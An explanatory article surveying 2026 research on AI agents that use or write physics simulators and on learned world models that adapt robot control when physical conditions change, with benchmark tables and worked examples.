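A model that can run a simulator can use it to compute motion, but still has to decide what to measure. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026), released in September, tests this with 105 scenes in MuJoCo, a physics engine used in robotics. The model receives text, so the test doesn't depend on perception. It has 26 tools for tasks such as reading a position, applying a force, adding an object and moving time forward. The questions include which of several spheres is hollow and how much friction a surface has.

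The researchers allowed 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns per scene. Six of the seven models date from the first half of 2026, and the seventh, DeepSeek R1, is from January 2025. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns cover scenes that involve one physical concept and average over all four turn limits.

| Model | 5 turns | 20 turns | One concept, short measurement | One concept, long measurement |
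|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 80.6 | 36.7 |
| GLM-5 | 46.7 | 48.6 | 61.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 1.7 |

More turns helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 but not GPT-5.5. DeepSeek R1 averaged 48.5 percent, close to GPT-5.5's 50.0 percent, even though only about half of the figures in its reasoning came from the simulator, compared with 73 percent for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek R1 seems to have answered many questions from what it already knew about physics.

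Chan and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last column to long measurements, in which each step depends on the previous result. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models did much better on scenes that need equally long measurements and combine two or more concepts. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 percent on those scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.3. The 15 scenes in the last column may be hard for some other reason, such as their subjects, which include ladders and torque.

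The researchers list six types of failure, with an example of each. In one, DeepSeek R1 was supposed to find the friction on a ramp by tilting it until a block slid. Instead, it calculated an answer from the block's starting position and stopped after two of its five turns. In another, Qwen 3.5 ran a pendulum for only 0.1 seconds, saw no movement and used the textbook formula. Its answer of 2.843 seconds was close enough to the correct 2.837 to count as right.

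In the other four examples, the fault lies at least partly with the scene or the answer key:

- Asked which rope was under more tension, GLM-5 correctly named the rope, but the key listed the weight hanging from it.
- Asked how a platform's spin changes when weights move inwards, GLM-5 gave a ratio, but the key expected the number of an object.
- GPT-5.5 used a disk's mass as the simulator reported it, 3.14 kilograms, but the question said 2.
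- Kimi K2.5 found that a block with high friction slid 40 times as far as one with low friction, because the scene file had the friction values wrong. It noticed the contradiction and trusted the simulator.

The last two cases matter for any agent with a simulator, because the agent has to decide what to trust when the simulator contradicts the task or basic physics. The researchers also found that automatic grading had wrongly rejected 150 answers, about 5 percent of all runs, for reasons such as rounding or wording. The true scores are therefore somewhat higher than those in the table.

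### Writing the simulator

*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents can write a simulator themselves. It uses 168 scenes from 61 computer graphics papers, including smoke rising, cloth falling on a sharp edge and a cube dropping into water. Each task comes with the shapes, the materials and the code that draws the video. The agent writes only the solver, which calculates the next state from the current one. It has 30 minutes and can't use an existing physics engine or the internet.

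A solver that fails to run scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the average of two marks. GPT-5.6 Sol gives one by comparing 20 frames of the video with a description of what should happen, and a program gives the other by checking the recorded motion against physical laws such as conservation of momentum. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the models being tested, but its marks agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

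GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 46.7. Five other models from 2026 scored between 17.1 and 29.3. All seven models submitted a solver for at least 88 percent of the tasks, but many solvers did not work. GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers produced a complete simulation in 82 percent of tasks, compared with 38 percent for Kimi K2.7 Code, the lowest-scoring model. Counting only solvers that ran, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 59 percent and Kimi K2.7 Code about 45. Much of the difference between their overall scores therefore comes from how often their code ran.

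The instructions told agents to save a working version early and make at most two rounds of corrections, and GPT-5.6 Sol used only about 9 of its 30 minutes. In real use, an agent could call an engine such as MuJoCo for many of these scenes. The scores therefore measure how well agents write physics code quickly and from scratch, which is harder than what most agents would need to do.

Some simulations looked right but had inconsistent physics. For a scene in which a ball sets off a chain of collisions, GPT-5.6 Sol's solver scored 99.5 for its video and 73.7 for its physics. The balls did not overlap, and the forces between them cancelled as they should, but the recorded outside forces did not account for the change in total momentum. The solver may have moved the balls incorrectly, or it may have moved them correctly but failed to record a force.

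Other simulations obeyed physical laws but failed to reproduce the event. In one task, an elastic ball should hit a wall, flatten and recover its shape. In GPT-5.6 Sol's version the ball hardly moved, but the simulation still got a fairly high physics mark because a ball at rest conserves momentum. The same model's wind turbine barely turned and got a perfect physics mark. An agent that checks its own simulator only against conservation laws could miss this kind of error, so it also needs to compare the simulator with something it has observed.

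## Learned models for control when the physics changes

LeCun recommends learned dynamics models for robots, and by 2026 such models could control real robot arms. But they learn from recordings of particular machines under particular conditions, and their predictions go wrong when a motor wears out, a load gets heavier or the objects have new shapes.

### Planning with predicted encodings

Most of these models have two main parts. An encoder turns each camera image into an encoding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor takes the encoding and an action and predicts the next encoding. A planner can then compare rollouts of many action sequences before the robot moves.

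If the encoder and predictor train only to make prediction accurate, the encoder can give every image the same encoding. The Dreamer agents avoid this with a third network that rebuilds the image from its encoding, so the encoding has to keep what the image shows. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. During training, it predicts 16 steps ahead from recorded moments, a critic network estimates the reward beyond them, and an actor network learns to choose the actions that lead to the most reward. DreamerV3 can then act without searching for a plan. With one set of settings, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human players. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World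 Models* (2025) reports that its successor, Dreamer 4, collected diamonds after learning only from recordings, without playing the game during training.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) leaves out the reconstruction. Its encoder first learned from a large collection of videos by predicting missing parts. The researchers then froze the encoder, so it could no longer cheat, and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans towards an image of the goal by looking for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

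| predicted encoding after a₁, …, a_T − encoding of the goal image |

The search samples sequences of actions at random, keeps those that end closest to the goal, samples new ones similar to them and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action and then plans again. In labs absent from the training data, the arm came within 4 centimetres of its target in three reaching tasks. Planning takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates video frames, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

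*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scaled this design up to 8 billion parameters and trained it on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell so regularly with training compute that a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the error of the two largest. In simulation, models could move an arm to a position after about 10²⁰ training operations, but needed about 10²² to push an object towards a target.

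Success at getting around an obstacle also depended on how the models were trained. With training rollouts of only two steps, small models often beat larger ones on this task. When training ended with ten-step rollouts, larger models did better, as they had on simpler tasks.

On a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67 percent of trials, lifted one in 50 percent, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27 percent. π0.5, a policy that maps images and written instructions directly to actions, succeeded in 5, 0 and 53 percent of trials on the same tasks. The two were trained differently and received their goals in different forms, so their results are only loosely comparable. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because its training instructions rarely contained the word "lift".

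### Predicting and acting in one network

Many robotics researchers now train one network, called a world-action model, to output both future video and actions. In older designs, a small separate policy took the world model's output as input, so the policy learned nothing from the prediction training and inherited the errors in the rollouts. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives these problems as the reason for the move to a single network. The single network can also learn from videos without recorded actions.

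Some of these systems, such as DreamZero, still predict the future while they control the robot. Fast-WAM predicts video only during training and then outputs actions alone (*Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models*, 2026). *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that most of the benefit in the Fast-WAM experiments came from training on video prediction, rather than from predicting the future at run time. Training to predict observations similarly helped agents in terminals and household games.

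Fast-WAM therefore has an implicit world model. This makes it faster, but because it makes no predictions, the robot can't use prediction errors as a warning signal.

### Detecting the change

The usual framework for these models, which Zhu sets out, assumes that the transition function stays the same within an environment. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) broke that assumption by training DreamerV3 to make a simulated robot walk, then either doubling gravity or halving the strength of the motors.

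DreamerV3 already calculates how far its predicted encodings are from the real ones, and this error jumps when the physics changes. A fixed threshold would not work well, because the error also moves around while the agent is still learning. Yang instead compares each error with the average and standard deviation of recent ones, and adds up the excess:

z = (error − recent average) / recent standard deviation

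S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5), with an alarm when S exceeds 8

The following series is invented. The recent average error is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Yang's method would update both as new errors arrive, but here they stay fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. The physics changes just before the sixth reading.

| Reading | Error | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
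| 3 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 8.5 (alarm) |

The third reading is high by chance, and S shrinks again afterwards. Once the physics changes, the errors stay high, and S passes 8 on the third reading after the change. An alarm for any error above 1.55 would have gone off at the chance bump and missed the sixth reading. In three runs with doubled gravity, Yang's detector raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change and never before it. It would probably miss gradual wear, because the recent average would rise along with the errors.

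### Discarding old experience

DreamerV3 trains on stored experience, and after the physics changes, most of that experience reflects the old physics. When the alarm goes off, Yang's system cuts the store from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000. It keeps all the networks, on the assumption that the change affects how the robot moves but not how to read its sensors.

Yang compared this with two alternatives. One kept all the data and continued training. The other kept the data but replaced the predictor with an untrained one. The table shows the average return (total reward per episode), which was about 900 before the change.

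| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | New predictor | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors at half strength | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data gave the fastest recovery, though the agent with a new predictor nearly caught up. In these runs, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change. Under doubled gravity, the agent recovered to about the same level when the detector triggered the response instead. The runs cover one walking task, and all continued from the same trained agent, so the results may vary more than they appear to.

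Discarding old data can also hurt performance. When Yang raised gravity by only 50%, the agent that kept all its data returned to about 900, while the one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still useful. Yang's system drops data by age, whether or not it is still correct, whereas an agent with written rules can remove just the rule that failed.

### Fast and slow corrections

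Retraining takes thousands of frames, which is too slow for a robot arm that has just picked up something heavy. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the predictions without changing the network's weights. This is difficult because a heavy load and an accidental bump look alike at first, but only the load should change later predictions.

Their model, ε-WM, combines three fixed predictors and gives more weight to whichever has recently been most accurate. Each predictor also has two memories, which change after every error. In simplified form:

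new fast memory = 0.8 × fast memory + 0.2 × response to the latest error

new slow memory = slow memory + gain × response to the latest error

The fast memory reacts at once but fades to about a tenth of its strength after ten steps. The slow memory doesn't fade and builds up when errors persist, with a smaller gain when the errors are noisy. The model receives 64 steps of real movement and then predicts the next 40, about two seconds, without new observations. During the prediction, the slow memory and the weights on the predictors stay fixed.

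On five simulated datasets with changes such as new loads, worn joints and weaker motors, ε-WM's average error was 16 to 34 percent lower than the best of ten other models. Removing the fast correction mainly raised the error on the first predicted step, and removing the slow one mainly raised it on the last. On recordings of real aircraft with engine or control-surface faults, ε-WM's error was at least 13 percent lower than any other model's. Better predictions also improved control. When a joint of a simulated running robot failed, a planner using ε-WM achieved a return of 93.1, compared with 79.3 for the next best model.

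The model was trained on recordings with changes of this kind. Zhang and colleagues tested it on changes outside its training range in only one dataset, where its advantage over the closest competitor shrank to 5.9 percent. It also works from exact measurements such as joint angles, not from camera images.

### Adapting from context alone

*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a set of recent transitions to read, as a language model reads examples in its prompt. Each transition contains an image, an action and the image that followed. The weights never change after training and there is no error to calculate, so the model has to work out the physics from the transitions.

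In one test environment, a hidden rule changes how commands move an agent around a grid. For example, the rule might rotate the commands so that "up" moves the agent right. The researchers trained the model on single rules and tested it on unseen pairs of rules. They also altered the records to find out what information the model was using. The table shows, in percent, how often the model predicted the next state correctly and how often a planner using it reached the goal.

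| Records supplied | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| 256 from the right rules | 69.1 | 42.3 |
| 256 from the right rules, on a different map | 69.1 | 40.8 |
| 256 from the wrong rules | 22.0 | 2.4 |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| 256 from the right rules, in reverse order | 69.1 | 42.3 |

The model clearly learned the rules from the records rather than recognising the map. The experiment did not include rule changes partway through a task, but the last rows suggest they would be a problem. Records from the wrong rules were worse than none, and the model does not use the order of the records, so it cannot identify the newest ones. Something else, such as Yang's detector, would have to remove the outdated records.

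More training made the records more useful, but accurate predictions did not always lead to good control. In a second environment with keys and doors, a planner that knew the true distance to the goal succeeded nearly every time with the largest models. A planner that had to estimate the distance did worse with the same predictions. In the grid environment, the records' benefit for reaching goals peaked at 45.9 percentage points and fell to 26.6 with the most training.

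### Language models on the same physical tasks

A learned dynamics model can produce a numerical prediction error after every step, and both Yang's detector and ε-WM depend on that error. A language model that writes actions directly produces no such number unless someone asks it for a forecast, but it doesn't have to train on the domain first, as the learned model does. Two studies from November 2026 compare the approaches on the same tasks.

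In *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes*, Yin, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a simulated task in which a small disk pushes a block into the position shown in a goal image. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 four short recordings of pushing. For each one, Opus forecast where the disk and block would go, then saw the true positions and its errors. It could read a fixed record of this conversation before choosing actions. The three other controllers used learned dynamics models trained on 20,000 longer recordings and searched through 9,000 action sequences per decision. The table shows the percentage of tasks each controller completed with familiar shapes, which appeared in the recordings, and new shapes, which did not.

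| Controller | Familiar shapes | New shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 without the record | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Opus 5.5 with the record | 67.5 | 62.7 |
| JEPA-WM | 63.0 | 28.7 |
| DINO-WM | 31.0 | 18.7 |
| LeWM | 24.0 | 14.7 |

The best learned model matched Opus on familiar shapes but lost more than half its success on new ones. To find out why, Yin and colleagues turned DINO-WM's predictions back into images. DINO-WM could represent a new shape but could not predict what happens when something pushes it. It predicted a new block well until the disk touched it, and then the predicted block shrank, to 64 percent of its proper area by the fifth step.

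Opus needed the record for local facts, such as how far a given command moves the disk. It succeeded on 11 of 60 tasks with new shapes when it had no record, on 28 after reading the same recordings without making forecasts, and on 38 with the full record. An unrelated conversation of the same length did not help.

The comparison favours Opus in some ways. It received the block's measured positions during practice, unlike the learned models, and it was trained on much of the web. The researchers also left out tasks in which the disk first had to circle to the far side of the block. On a real arm, Opus succeeded in 10 of 20 trials with a similar record and 7 without it, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 11. These are too few trials to show which is better. Each decision takes a long call to the language model, so the method suits only slow tasks.

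In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra read the source code of simulated environments and wrote a program to control each one. The programs run without the language model. The table shows how many steps of experience each method needed to reach a target score. The target was the lowest final score among three runs of PPO, a standard method that learns a policy without a world model.

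| Task | PPO | DreamerV3 | Astra's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Landing in wind | 2,566,667 | 700,000 | 50,630 |
| Walking on two legs | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |
| Walking over obstacles | 666,667 | 566,667 | 59,193 |

The targets were low, especially for walking over obstacles, where PPO itself did badly. DreamerV3 eventually scored higher than Astra's programs on both walking tasks but lower on both landing tasks. The programs also did worse than the best learning methods at controlling running robots and a robot hand from recorded data, where precise movements matter most.

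Astra did not always need the source code. In still air, its landing programs scored 291 without the code and 290 with it, perhaps because Astra already knew this popular test environment. The score for walking on level ground fell from 296 to 236 without the code.

Some changes are easy to handle when the environment's source code is available. One set of programs steered around moving obstacles in an 8 × 8 room but succeeded 15 to 19 percent of the time in smaller rooms with random starting positions. After Astra read the new environment's code and revised the programs once, without any practice, they succeeded every time. But no updated source code describes the wear in a robot's joint, so a controller has to learn about it from the robot's movements. Neither study changed the physics during a task, so they don't show whether a language model would notice such a change as quickly as Yang's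 detector or ε-WM.
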